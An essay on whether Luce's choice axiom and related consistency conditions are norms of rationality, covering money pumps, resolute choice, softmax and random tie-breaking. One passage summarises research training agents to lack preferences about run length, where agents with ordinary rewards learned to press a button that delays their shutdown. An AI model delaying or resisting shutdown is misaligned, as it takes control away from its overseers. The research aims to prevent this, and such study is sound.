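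### Agreeing to an axiom about odds

Even if we trust the endorsements, they concern rules about single choices, while Luce's axiom is about probabilities. Someone can satisfy Luce's axiom and still often break Nielsen and Rehbeck's rule about irrelevant alternatives. The commuter takes the car, train and bus with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and without the bus she takes the car 2/3 of the time. If we compare a morning with all three options to one with only the car and the train, the chance that she switches from car to train is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and the chance that she switches from train to car is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. She would therefore break the rule in 40% of such comparisons.

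Nielsen and Rehbeck's consistency axiom conflicts with Luce's model even more directly. It requires a person to choose the same way every time she faces the same pair, whereas under Luce's positivity assumption she sometimes picks each option. The 85% of subjects who adopted consistency were, if anything, rejecting random choice. But Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they could not identify indifference or a taste for randomising, so a subject may have wanted consistency only when she had a clear preference.

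Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, connect the two kinds of axiom by turning a random choice rule into a deterministic one that keeps only the options a person chooses often enough. For a cut-off λ between 0 and 1, an option on a menu counts as choosable if its probability is at least λ times that of the most popular option there. They then ask whether there is a single preference ranking, possibly with pairs the person can't compare, such that the choosable options on every menu are exactly those to which no other option there is preferred. A choice rule is maximally rational if it passes this test at every cut-off.

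Luce's rule always satisfies contraction consistency when an option counts as choosable if its weight is at least λ times the largest weight on the menu. Removing other options cannot raise the largest weight, so a choosable option stays choosable. Someone who endorses contraction consistency therefore has no reason to object to Luce's rule, provided she applies that consistency requirement to what a person chooses often enough and not to every single choice.

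That is weaker than endorsing ratio independence. Suppose the commuter keeps her usual odds except when the car is at the garage. On those days she chooses the train over the bus by two to one instead of three to one. She breaks Luce's axiom, but she too passes Ok and Tserenjigmid's test at every cut-off, so a person could accept everything the test requires and see nothing wrong with her choices.

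## Should a rational choice ignore the options not taken?

Luce's axiom appeals as a norm largely because it resembles Arrow's condition for choices that don't involve chance. If those choices may depend on options the agent doesn't take, there is little reason for her odds of choosing one option over another to stay fixed when the menu changes. Contraction consistency is the least demanding condition of this kind.

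The commuter breaks it if she always drives on ordinary days but takes the bus whenever a strike stops the trains. Most people would find this strange, but explaining what she is doing wrong is harder.

### The best option on a large menu

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed contraction consistency as a requirement on rational decisions, and in 1959 Arrow studied the weak axiom, a stronger condition. Amartya Sen later split the weak axiom into two conditions, alpha, which is contraction consistency, and beta. Under beta, if an agent may choose either of two options from a menu, and may still choose one of them after more options are added, then she may still choose the other.

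Sen explained the conditions with an example from sport. Under alpha, a world champion from Pakistan must also be champion of Pakistan. Under beta, if two players share the Pakistani title and one is a world champion, the other must be too.

Anyone who picks the best available option by a fixed ranking satisfies both conditions. If the car is at least as good as everything on the full menu, it is at least as good as everything on any part of it. If the car and the bus are equally good, no larger menu can make one of them best without the other.

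This argument persuades only someone who already agrees that a rational agent follows a ranking that doesn't change with the menu. Following such a ranking amounts to satisfying the weak axiom, so the premise is almost the same as the conclusion. Sen gave an example of someone with a different aim, who wants as much cake as she can get without taking the largest slice. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she picks the medium one. If the large slice is removed, she picks the small one, because the medium slice is now the largest. She violates alpha, although she has a clear aim and achieves it both times.

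### Choosing in stages

Decision trees offer a way to criticise the commuter without assuming that she ranks her options. Suppose on an ordinary day she must decide by seven whether to take the train. If she doesn't take it, she chooses between the car and the bus at eight.

| Tree | First choice | Second choice | How she travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | car, train or bus | none | car |
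| In stages | train, or wait | car or bus | train or bus |

In both decision trees, she can drive, take the train or take the bus. She drives if she chooses among all three at once, but never if she chooses in stages, because once the train is no longer an option she takes the bus instead of driving. Only her own choices keep her from driving, which is what she would have picked at the start.

Arif Ahmed's *Rational choice* builds a definition of rationality on this kind of failure. He imagines a restaurant A that serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and a restaurant B that serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. A diner would be happy with ham or salad if all four dishes were on one menu, and she doesn't mind which restaurant she goes to. She orders ham if salad is also available but tuna if it isn't, so at B she gets ham, but at A she gets tuna, which she would not have chosen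 from all four dishes.

To state the definition, write O(T) for all the outcomes in a decision tree T, and R(T) for the outcomes that an agent's choices may lead her to. As before, Γ(A) is the set of options she may choose from menu A. Ahmed calls her choices rational if, for every tree T,

R(T) ⊆ Γ(O(T)).

An agent passes this test if she never ends up with something she would have rejected in a single choice among all the outcomes. If she fails, she has a reason to change, whatever other people consider rational, because her choices keep her from getting what she would have picked.

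The diner could pass in this tree by always going to B, without changing what she orders. The commuter has no similar fix, because she can reach the car only through the choice between car and bus, where she takes the bus.

### Must every route lead to the same outcomes?

The economist Peter Hammond used a stronger principle, which he called consequentialism. If an agent cares only about outcomes, he argued, then the shape of the tree shouldn't affect which outcomes she may reach. Two trees with the same possible outcomes must lead to the same acceptable results, so for every tree T,

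R(T) = Γ(O(T)).

Both of Sen's conditions follow. If a menu B is part of a larger menu A, we can draw a tree whose first node has one branch leading to B and a separate branch for each of A's other options.

- For alpha, suppose she may choose x from A, and x is in B. By Hammond's principle, x must be a possible result of the tree. The only way to reach x is to go to B and choose it there, so she may choose x from B.
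- For beta, suppose she may choose either x or y from B, and may choose y from A. Then y must be a possible result of the tree, so she may go to B. Once there she may choose x, which makes x a possible result too. By the principle, she may therefore choose x from A.

Ahmed thinks Hammond's principle asks for too much. Suppose a search committee finds three candidates equally suitable but has to eliminate them one at a time. It drops whoever comes last in the alphabet, then picks at random between the other two. This violates Hammond's principle, because in a single choice the committee might have appointed any of the three. But the members only wanted a suitable person, and they are certain to get one. The first candidate dropped may complain that this is unfair, but he can't show that the members have failed by their own standards.

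A moral example from Joseph Horton also gives a reason to doubt beta. You can save one child or two from a collapsing building, but either rescue will crush your arms. Many people think that you may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but that it would be wrong to save only one child when you could save both. If saving both is impossible, you may either do nothing or save one. Someone who is willing to choose any morally permissible option therefore violates beta, although she satisfies alpha and her choices pass Ahmed's test.

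Some violations of alpha pass the test too. Ahmed describes a diner who would take either fruit or ice cream from a menu of fruit, ice cream and cheese, but only fruit when there is no cheese. She also takes ice cream over cheese, and cheese over fruit. Any division of the three desserts into smaller menus leaves ice cream on at least one of them, and from any menu with ice cream she takes only fruit or ice cream. She can therefore always choose a smaller menu that gets her something she would have accepted from the full one. Ahmed concludes that her choices are odd but not irrational.

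The example depends on her accepting more than one dessert from the full menu. Suppose instead that an agent accepts exactly one option from any menu, and that she picks x from a large menu A but y from a smaller menu B that still contains x. In the tree used for Hammond's argument, she can reach x only through B, where she takes y. She therefore never ends up with x, the only outcome she accepts from A. So even Ahmed's weaker test requires contraction consistency for agents who never regard two options as equally acceptable.

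### Paying for what was free

A money pump shows how such choices can lose an agent money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because a $500 raise doesn't make up for the lost prestige. But she prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 raise is large enough to outweigh the loss of prestige.

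Anyone with a cycle like this violates contraction consistency, because whichever contract she would pick from all three, she would pick one of the others over it if only those two were available.

If a dean charged her for a series of swaps that led back to the full professorship, she could avoid the loss by looking ahead. Gustafsson therefore relies on a pump that works even if she knows every offer in advance. Applied to the contracts, it has three steps:

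1. The dean offers to let her keep the full professorship for good if she pays $20.
2. If she refuses, he offers the associate professorship in exchange for it.
3. If she refuses again, he offers the assistant professorship in exchange for it.

She could keep the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. But she can predict that she would accept the last one, because she prefers assistant to full. Her second choice would therefore be between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. Her first choice is then between associate and paying $20 to stay full professor. If she still prefers full at that price, she pays. Paying ends the sequence immediately, so the argument doesn't need to assume that she would go on trusting her own judgment after a mistake.

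This pump works only on agents whose preferences between pairs form a cycle, and some people violate contraction consistency without having such a cycle. Ahmed describes a drinker who always takes the larger amount of wine when she has two options, but wants exactly one glass when she can choose between none, one and two. At a party, someone offers her a glass and then, if she accepts, another. She will end up with either no wine or two glasses. If the host offered to limit her to one glass for a small fee, she would have a reason to pay, even though she was already free to drink just one.

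But she has that reason only if she judges the evening by what she would pick from all three amounts. If she instead compares the one glass she would pay for with the two she would otherwise drink, she prefers two and keeps her money. The pump therefore needs an extra assumption here about which menu shows what she really wants.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer has the same structure, but more is at stake. Every week for 100 weeks, a man can accept $10,000 in return for a permanent increase in pain that is too small to notice. Each offer looks worth taking, but if he takes them all he ends up a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never have chosen from the full range of outcomes. On the standard view his preferences are irrational because they violate alpha. Ahmed thinks they are reasonable, and that the man should keep the whole range in mind and stop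 at some point. The argument about agents with exactly one choice implies that this can work only if he would accept more than one stopping point. If he had a single favourite, he would go past it whenever the last choice was between that level and the next.

### Sticking to a plan

Gustafsson's argument assumes that what is rational at a choice node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, a premise he calls Decision-Tree Separability. The argument about the commuter relies on this premise too, because it assumes that after letting the train go, she will choose between the car and the bus as she would on a strike day, when no train was ever available.

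*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this premise. An agent who sees what the exploiter is doing can refuse the trade, which may mean taking an option she likes less at that node but leaves her better off overall.

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea as resolute choice. A resolute agent decides on a plan at the start and carries it out, even where she would have chosen differently if she had reached the same node without a plan. A resolute commuter decides at seven o'clock to drive and does so at eight, although on a strike day she would take the bus from the same menu. She violates contraction consistency in single choices, but choosing in stages never makes her give up the car, so neither the decision-tree argument nor the money-pump argument is evidence that she has done anything wrong.

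Gustafsson replies that it matters how a plan is supposed to have this effect. He considers several possibilities, including these:

| What adopting a plan does | Gustafsson's reply |
|---|---|
| It changes her preferences so that she wants to follow the plan | If she must give up her original preferences to avoid the loss, they were irrational |
| It makes her unable to depart from the plan | People can depart from their plans, and binding oneself is an extra option that the original tree doesn't contain |
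| It gives her a preference for keeping to the plan | A past decision is no reason to act once the reasons for it no longer apply |
| It guides her only where she doesn't prefer to do something else | She does prefer to do something else in the pump with three offers, so she still pays |

The reply about changed preferences is convincing. Someone who escapes the pump by acquiring new preferences has not defended the old ones.

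His reply about keeping to a plan is less decisive. Gustafsson compares the lost chance to keep a contract for free with a sunk cost, a loss that the resolute agent can no longer undo. But the claim that such losses can't matter is close to Separability itself, which she denies. She still has to explain why losing the train should make her prefer the bus when a strike is the cause, but not when she has let the train go herself.

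Gustafsson is right that an agent who can bind herself in advance faces a different decision tree. But someone who builds an agent may be able to decide which tree it will face, and could remove the later choice. The money pump may then show that certain preferences are irrational without giving the designer a practical reason to avoid them.

### When the menu is evidence

Luce and Howard Raiffa described a well-known exception in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or a more expensive steak. He would choose steak in a good restaurant, but he doubts that this is one, so he orders salmon. The waiter then tells him that snails and frogs' legs are also available. He hates both but changes his order to steak, because only a good kitchen would serve snails and frogs' legs.

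He took salmon when the only options were steak and salmon, but he takes steak from the longer menu. This is sensible, yet it seems to violate contraction consistency. The usual reply is that he has learned something about the steak, and would have ordered it from the short menu too if he had known about the kitchen from the start. On this reading, contraction consistency applies only to choices made with the same information, so he doesn't violate it.

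It may be hard to keep information the same, as the LessWrong post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* argues with three bets:

| Bet | Prize | Wins if |
|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | £30 | the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1 |
| C | £20 | 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173 |

If only A and B are available, the post's author puts B's chance of winning at a little under 25%. That makes B worth less than £7.50 on average, so he prefers A. When C is added, it suggests a factorisation that he thinks is more likely than not to be correct. If it is correct, as it turns out to be, the smallest prime factor is 71 and B wins, so he picks B from the longer menu.

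Commenters replied that once he had seen C, he would also pick B when offered only A and B. One can therefore test the axiom by showing someone every option before offering any menu. The author answered that every real offer carries some information, and another commenter added that nobody can take in all possible information in advance.

This limits how the axiom applies to agents who can't work everything out. An ideal reasoner would already know the factors of 1,019,489, so she would learn nothing about B from seeing C. A person or machine with limited time may learn from any new option that a calculation is worth doing. Such an agent should let the menu affect its choice, but only through what it learns from the menu.

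### Manners, compromise and regret

Sen's (1993) example of a polite guest is harder to explain as learning. The guest would like an apple, and she takes one if there are two in the basket. If there is only one, she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last. She violates contraction consistency, because removing an apple she wasn't going to take changes her choice from an apple to nothing, even though she has learned nothing about the apple that remains.

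Sen concluded that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent unless we know what they are trying to achieve. An observer who sees only what the guest takes, and doesn't know about her manners, might think she is confused about whether she likes apples.

Another LessWrong post, also called *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, suggests that a person may violate the axiom because she is balancing conflicting sides of herself. Suppose her sociable side prefers a dinner party to a walk with a friend, and the walk to an evening at home, while her solitary side ranks them in reverse. When all three are possible, she goes for the walk, a compromise in which neither side gives up much. If she can't stay at home, the walk is no longer a middle option, and she may go to the party. Some formal theories of bargaining can produce the same pattern, because they measure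 each side's concession against the best it could have got from the available options.

This explains her behaviour, but the argument about trees still applies to her. If she has to decide whether to stay at home before choosing between the walk and the party, she ends up at one extreme or the other instead of the compromise she would have picked from the full menu.

Minimax regret is a decision rule that depends on the menu by design. It is meant for choices where the agent can't assign probabilities. For each option, she works out how far it might fall short of the best available option in each circumstance, and then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose a farmer expects these profits, in thousands of dollars:

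| Crop | Dry summer | Wet summer | Largest regret without rice | Largest regret with rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Maize | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Rice | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

If she can grow only wheat or maize, she plants wheat. If she can also grow rice, she plants maize, because wheat now falls 8 short of the best crop in a wet summer. The option of growing rice changes her decision even though she doesn't take it.

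In 1954 Chernoff treated this as an objection to the rule rather than to contraction consistency. An example of choosing in stages supports him. Suppose one merchant sells wheat and maize seed, another sells wheat and rice seed, and the farmer can visit only one. Between wheat and rice, the largest regret is 8 for wheat and 10 for rice, so she would plant wheat. She therefore plants wheat whichever merchant she visits, although she would have picked maize if offered all three crops. She fails even Ahmed's test, unless she keeps using the regrets she calculated at the start, as a resolute agent would.

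A defender of the rule could say that the farmer will feel bad in a wet summer if she could have planted rice. But then her feelings are part of what happens to her, and the table of profits leaves them out.

### Putting the menu into the option

One can reply to the cases of both the guest and a farmer who feels regret that the options were not really the same on the two menus. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Once we describe the options properly, the guest never rejects from a smaller menu an option she chose from a larger one, so she satisfies the axiom.

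John Broome makes a similar argument about transitivity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, if the context affects how the agent sees an option, the option's description should include that effect, and if it doesn't, her preference shouldn't change.

This reply also explains why the argument about trees seems unfair in the guest's case. Suppose two rooms hold one apple each, and she may enter only one. She will leave either room with nothing, although she would have taken an apple if both had been in the same basket. But she has no reason to think she has defeated her own aims, because neither room contained an apple she could politely take. Her choice of rooms never included the outcome "one of two apples", so it isn't a staged version of choosing from the basket.

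But the same reply would excuse anyone's choices. The commuter could say that driving when trains are running is a different option from driving during a strike. If every option's description includes the full menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so every possible pattern of choice satisfies contraction consistency. Gustafsson makes the same point about cyclic preferences, which would also disappear if we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we liked.

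Broome therefore argues that we should treat two outcomes as distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care about leaving the last apple for someone else, so the guest's options are distinct. If it isn't reasonable to care whether unused trains are running, the commuter's two drives are the same option and she violates the axiom.

Gustafsson revises the rule to allow for outcomes so different that a rational person would neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Broome's version would treat these as the same outcome, since no preference between them is rational. In Gustafsson's version, two outcomes are the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. He uses this version to answer agents who say they dislike being money pumped. He argues that it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake, so these agents can't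 escape the pump by counting it as a difference between outcomes.

With such a limit, the axiom has content again, but it is no longer a purely formal test. To apply it to the guest, we first have to decide whether it is reasonable to care about good manners. Broome and Sen both think that we need a judgment about the person's reasons, but Broome uses that judgment to describe the options and keeps the axiom, whereas Sen takes the need for it to show that the axiom can't stand on its own.

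Ahmed would object to relying on reasons at all. He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would prefer agony next Tuesday to mild pain on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational because the day of the week is no reason for the preference. Ahmed answers that the man can lack a reason for his preference without having a reason to change it, and that nobody could show him that he fails by his own standards. Someone who agrees with Ahmed has no grounds for telling the commuter not to care about unused trains.

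If a bare preference about the menu is enough to make two options different, we can avoid judgments about reasons, but any agent can then satisfy contraction consistency by having enough such preferences. The axiom therefore rules out nothing that she might want to do.

Luce's axiom needs a similar limit, because it compares the odds of choosing one option over another across different menus. Suppose the guest takes an apple half the time when there are two, but never takes the last one. She breaks the axiom only if the last apple counts as the same option as one of a pair.

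## Should a rational agent ever choose at random?

Luce's axiom alone allows an agent to ignore the options she doesn't take and still choose the same thing every time. His standard model adds positivity, which gives every option on the menu some chance of being chosen. The main objection to using the model as a norm is that she must then sometimes choose options she ranks lower.

### What random choice costs

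Under expected utility theory, a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so a random choice is never worth more than the best option. The commuter's trips are worth 3 by car, 2 by train and 1 by bus. If she takes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, she gets

0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.5

on average, when she could have 3 by always driving.

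Having more options can also make her worse off. Without the bus, she drives 2/3 of the time and averages about 2.67, so adding a bus service lowers her average, even though she doesn't have to use it. Pitis cites this effect as a clear sign that softmax policies conflict with expected utility.

A higher β reduces the loss. Under the softmax rule, the commuter averages about 2.58 at β = 1 and 2.95 at β = 3. For a single choice among n options, the loss is at most log(n)/β. Pitis also proves that an agent's average return over a sequence of decisions never falls as β rises. If only that return matters, we have no reason to stop at any finite β, and in the limit the agent always takes a best option.

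Pitis's axioms exclude an agent who always takes the best of three unequal options. One of them, Policy monotonicity, requires a better action to have a strictly higher probability than a worse one. A commuter who always drives violates it if she prefers the train to the bus, because she gives both a probability of zero. Pitis calls this a minimal condition for rationality, but someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to accept it, because she gains nothing by taking the second-best option more often than the worst. He also treats the ability to choose as valuable in itself, but the commuter has that ability even if she always drives.

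### Breaking ties at random

The objection doesn't apply to ties. If the car and the train are equally good, any random choice between them is worth as much as either. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study what Luce's axiom implies without positivity, which they consider "unduly restrictive" because it may lead an agent to choose dominated options.

They use the 1957 version, the product formula p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A). Here Γ(A) contains the options with a probability above zero on menu A. They prove that a choice rule satisfies the formula exactly when two conditions hold for every menu A and every smaller menu B inside it:

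1. Γ satisfies the weak axiom.
2. If a is in B and the agent may choose a from A, then p(a, B) = p(a, A) / p(B, A).

The second is the consistency condition for conditional probabilities that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi proposed in the 1950s. It requires that when some options drop out, the probabilities of the remaining ones all grow by the same factor.

To prove one direction, suppose the formula holds and p(B, A) is above zero. Then for any option a in B, p(a, A) is above zero exactly when p(a, B) is. So the options she may choose from B are the options in B that she may choose from A, as the weak axiom requires. Dividing the formula by p(B, A) gives the second condition.

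Conversely, suppose both conditions hold. If she may choose a from A, the second condition is the formula rearranged. If she never chooses a from A, the left side of the formula is zero, and we have to show the right side is zero too. Either she never chooses anything in B from A, so p(B, A) is zero, or she sometimes chooses something else in B, and then the weak axiom makes p(a, B) zero.

An agent who satisfies the axiom therefore behaves as if she followed two steps. She keeps the highest-ranked options on the menu, then chooses among them in proportion to fixed weights. For an option a in Γ(A),

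p(a, A) = v(a) / (sum of the weights of all options in Γ(A)),

and for any other option the probability is zero.

Suppose a second commuter finds the car and the train equally good and both better than the bus. She breaks ties with a weight of 2 for the car and 1 for the train.

| Menu | Car | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Car and train | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |
| Car and bus | 1 | – | 0 |
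| Train and bus | – | 1 | 0 |

To check the formula, let B contain the train and the bus. She takes the train from B with probability 1, and from the full menu she picks an option in B with probability 1/3. The product is 1/3, which is the probability that she takes the train from the full menu. The weight of the bus doesn't matter, because the bus is never among the best options on these menus.

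She loses nothing by choosing at random, so the theorem describes a way to satisfy Luce's axiom that agrees with expected utility. But she would also lose nothing by changing her odds. If she took the car only half the time when the bus wasn't running, she would violate the second condition, but every trip would still be as good as possible.

Expected utility therefore allows an agent to break ties at random but doesn't require the odds between two tied options to stay the same across menus. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the weights may reflect past experiences and mental associations unrelated to how good the options are. If so, it is hard to see why rationality would require those associations to have the same effect on every menu.

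### Why the theorem doesn't support softmax

Under the softmax rule, every option has a positive probability, so Γ(A) is always the whole menu and the weak axiom holds whatever the values are. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a softmax agent from one that is indifferent between all the options, even though the softmax agent usually assigns them different values.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give an example of the same problem. Someone takes x over y 99% of the time, and never takes a third option when either is available. Her choices pass the formal test for choosing at random only among ties, but she more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or changes mood. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for choosing at random only among ties.

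Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect the two rules through a limit. Suppose the second commuter values the car and the train at 3 and the bus at 1, and chooses each option with probability proportional to its tie-breaking weight times exp(β × value). If the bus has a weight of 1, she takes it about 4.3% of the time at β = 1, but only 0.08% of the time at β = 3. The odds of car to train stay at two to one throughout. As β grows without limit, her choices approach the rule in the theorem, in which value determines the best options and the weights only break ties. The softmax rule agrees with expected utility only in this limit.

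### When the options are hard to compare

A person can lack a preference between two options without finding them equally good. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a week in the mountains with breakfast (A), the same week without breakfast (A−) and a week by the sea (B). She prefers A to A−, but can't say how either compares with B. If B and A− were equally good to her, she would have to prefer A to B, and she doesn't.

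A natural rule for her is to discard any option that is worse than another on the menu, then choose at random among the rest. If she uses a fair coin, her probabilities are:

| Menu | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A− | 1 | 0 | – |
| A and B | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| A− and B | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Her choices break the product formula. She takes A− from {A−, B} half the time, and from the full menu she picks something in {A−, B} half the time. The formula therefore gives A− a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on the full menu, but she never takes it from that menu. Changing the coin's odds would still break the formula, as long as she sometimes takes A− over B and sometimes takes B from all three. Luce's 1959 version would allow her choices, as it allowed those of the commuter with two taxis.

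Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) identify the condition that separates the traveller from someone who is indifferent. A person who chooses at random only because of ties must sometimes take x from a menu containing it if she sometimes takes x over *some* option that she may choose from that menu. If her preferences have gaps, this follows only when she sometimes takes x over *every* option that she may choose there. The traveller sometimes takes A− over B but never over A, so she meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Luce's product formula makes a person's possible choices satisfy the weak axiom, so it requires the stronger condition.

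It isn't obvious that she is irrational. She passes the test of maximal rationality from Ok and Tserenjigmid's later paper at every cut-off, because her choices always fit a single incomplete ranking. Ok and Tserenjigmid argue that being decisive is different from being consistent, and cite von Neumann and Morgenstern among many authors who see nothing irrational in incomplete preferences. Anyone who wants to make the product formula a requirement of rationality must either argue that a rational agent can compare all options or forbid her to choose at random when she can't.

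The traveller does have a problem when she chooses in stages. Suppose she can book A today or wait, and tomorrow only A− and B will be left. If she tosses a fair coin both times, she ends up with A− a quarter of the time, as the product formula gives, although she would never pick it from all three. She also fails Ahmed's test, since she may end up with A−. She can avoid this by remembering that she turned down A and refusing A− from then on, but tomorrow's choice will then depend on her earlier one, as it does for a resolute agent.

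Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train artificial agents to have such gaps in their preferences. They want agents that don't resist being shut down, so they train them to have no preference about how long they run, but to prefer better results for any given length of run. They define preferences by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random.

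In one of their simple grid worlds, an agent that presses a button to delay shutdown can reach a coin worth 3. Otherwise, the best coin it can reach is worth 2. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. Those with the new reward pressed it about half the time, then usually took the best coin they could reach.

Thornley and colleagues expect an advanced agent never to take an option when it prefers another available one, and to choose at random among the rest. Such an agent would break the product formula as the traveller does. Let A be a short run that collects the coin worth 2, A− a short run that collects one worth 1, and B a long run that collects the coin worth 3. The agent sometimes takes A− when the only alternative is B, but never when A is also available. Thornley and colleagues also reject applying the softmax rule to estimated values, because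 it would give every action a non-negligible probability and they want some actions' probabilities to fall to zero.

### Learning which option is best

An agent who doesn't yet know how good her options are has a reason to try ones that look worse. She doesn't strictly need to choose at random to do this. If she could calculate how much she would learn from trying each option, she could add that to the option's estimated value and choose the one with the highest total. But this calculation is often too hard, which is why random rules are useful.

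Simple rules of this kind don't produce Luce's ratios. In one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, a person usually takes the best option on the menu but sometimes tries the second best. Suppose the first commuter tries the second best one day in ten. On ordinary days she takes the car 90% of the time, the train 10% and the bus never. On strike days the bus is second best, so she takes it 10% of the time. The product formula would then require her to take the bus on 9% of ordinary days (0.1 × 0.9).

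The ε-greedy rule, common in reinforcement learning, has a similar effect. With probability ε the agent picks from the menu with equal chances, and otherwise it takes the best option. If ε is 0.3, the commuter takes the car with probability 0.8 and the bus with probability 0.1 on an ordinary day, so the odds are eight to one. On a strike day the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, and the odds fall below six to one.

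Thompson sampling uses what the agent believes about each action. The agent draws one possible value for each action according to those beliefs, then takes the action with the highest draw. In Pitis's example, action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, action b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and action c is certainly worth 3. There are four equally likely draws:

| Value of a | Value of b | Choice from a and b | Choice from a, b and c |
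|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | a | c |
| 2 | 4 | b | b |
| 5 | 0 | a | a |
| 5 | 4 | a | a |

When only a and b are available, the agent chooses a three times as often as b. Adding c, which the agent chooses a quarter of the time, reduces that ratio from 3 to 2. All of c's choices come from a, because c is best only when a and b are both at their worst, and in that case the agent would otherwise have chosen a. Luce's axiom would require c to take choices from a and b in proportion to their original shares, leaving a with 9/16 and b with 3/16.

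Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one available, given the agent's beliefs. Adding a new action can easily change those probabilities by different proportions, so the change in odds is not a defect of the rule. If an agent has good reason to choose at random in this way, it also has reason to let the odds between two actions depend on which other actions are available, except where its uncertainty takes a special form.

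### Opponents and bad memories

Choosing at random can also stop other people from predicting what you will do. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest plan against an opponent who may have worked out your habits is to play each move 1/3 of the time. Suppose one player can't play scissors but her opponent can. Her safest plan is then to play rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3. She loses an average of 1/3 of a point per round whether the opponent plays paper or scissors, and any other mix does worse against one of them.

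The odds of rock to paper have changed from 1:1 to 1:2, which violates Luce's axiom. She has to play paper more often because, without scissors, she can no longer beat an opponent who plays paper. This is consistent with expected utility theory. If the opponent's move doesn't depend on her plan, her best single move is still at least as good as any mix, so randomising helps only because the opponent may anticipate her.

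Limited memory gives a different reason to randomise. Pitis notes that an agent that can't fully observe its situation, and follows the same rule whenever things look the same, can sometimes do strictly better by choosing at random than by making any fixed choice. For example, a man has lost his keys, which are in his coat with probability 9/17, his bag with probability 4/17 or his desk with probability 4/17. He forgets each search afterwards, so he has to use the same probabilities every time. If he always looks in the coat, he may never find the keys.

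Write p for the chance that the keys are in a given place and q for the probability that he looks there on each search. If the keys are there, he needs 1/q searches on average. Over all three places, the expected number is

sum of p / q,

which is smallest when each q is proportional to the square root of p. He should therefore look in the coat 3/7 of the time, and in the bag and the desk 2/7 each. If he learns that the keys aren't in the desk, the chances for the coat and the bag both grow by the same factor, so the best odds between them stay at three to two. Here limited memory does lead to Luce's ratios.

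The result depends on his goal, however. Suppose he has time for only two searches and wants the best chance of finding the keys. He fails to find keys that are in a given place with probability (1 − q)², so he should maximise

sum of p × (1 − (1 − q)²).

At the maximum, p × (1 − q) is the same for every place he searches. With all three places available, he should look in the coat 7/11 of the time and in the bag and the desk 2/11 of the time each. With the desk ruled out, he should look in the coat 9/13 of the time and in the bag 4/13. Ruling out the desk changes the odds of coat to bag from 7:2 to 9:4, so he should break Luce's axiom.

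Even with unlimited searches, the searcher doesn't follow the softmax rule, because his odds depend on the ratio between the chances of success, not the difference. Pitis accepts that neither exploration nor partial observability singles out softmax or a value of β. Both can explain why an agent should choose at random, but the best probabilities depend on the details of the problem, and only some problems produce constant odds.

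### A weaker condition on probabilities

Regularity is a less demanding norm for random choice. It requires only that adding options never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. It follows from Luce's product formula, because p(a, A) equals p(a, B) multiplied by a number that is at most 1. In the examples above, the traveller, Pitis's Thompson sampler, the rock-paper-scissors player and the man with two searches all violate Luce's axiom but satisfy regularity.

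Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *‘Regular’ Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, call regularity arguably the weakest rationality property in the literature on random choice. For an agent who always makes the same choice from the same menu, regularity amounts to contraction consistency. They compare it with a condition on menus that only partly overlap. Suppose the first commuter takes the car 60% of the time and the train 30%. If a strike then stops the trains and a ferry service starts, the probability that she drives can rise by at most 30 percentage points under that condition, because she used to take the train 30% of the time.

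Dasgupta and Pattanaik prove that the two conditions are equivalent if the agent has a choice rule for every possible menu. This gives regularity some support, because anyone who accepts that an option can gain only the probability that the removed options lose must also accept regularity. But that idea is plausible only if changing the menu doesn't change the reasons for choosing the options that remain. Regularity therefore has the same exceptions as contraction consistency, including the polite guest who won't take the last apple.

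Regularity may also be too weak. Anyone who draws a ranking of all the options at random and takes the highest-ranked one available satisfies it, however much the rankings differ. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time he gives an opinion to decide whether to speak as a committed Republican or a committed socialist. One day he wants to outlaw all abortions, and the next he wants to spend federal money on abortion clinics. Most people would call him inconsistent, but his choices satisfy regularity.

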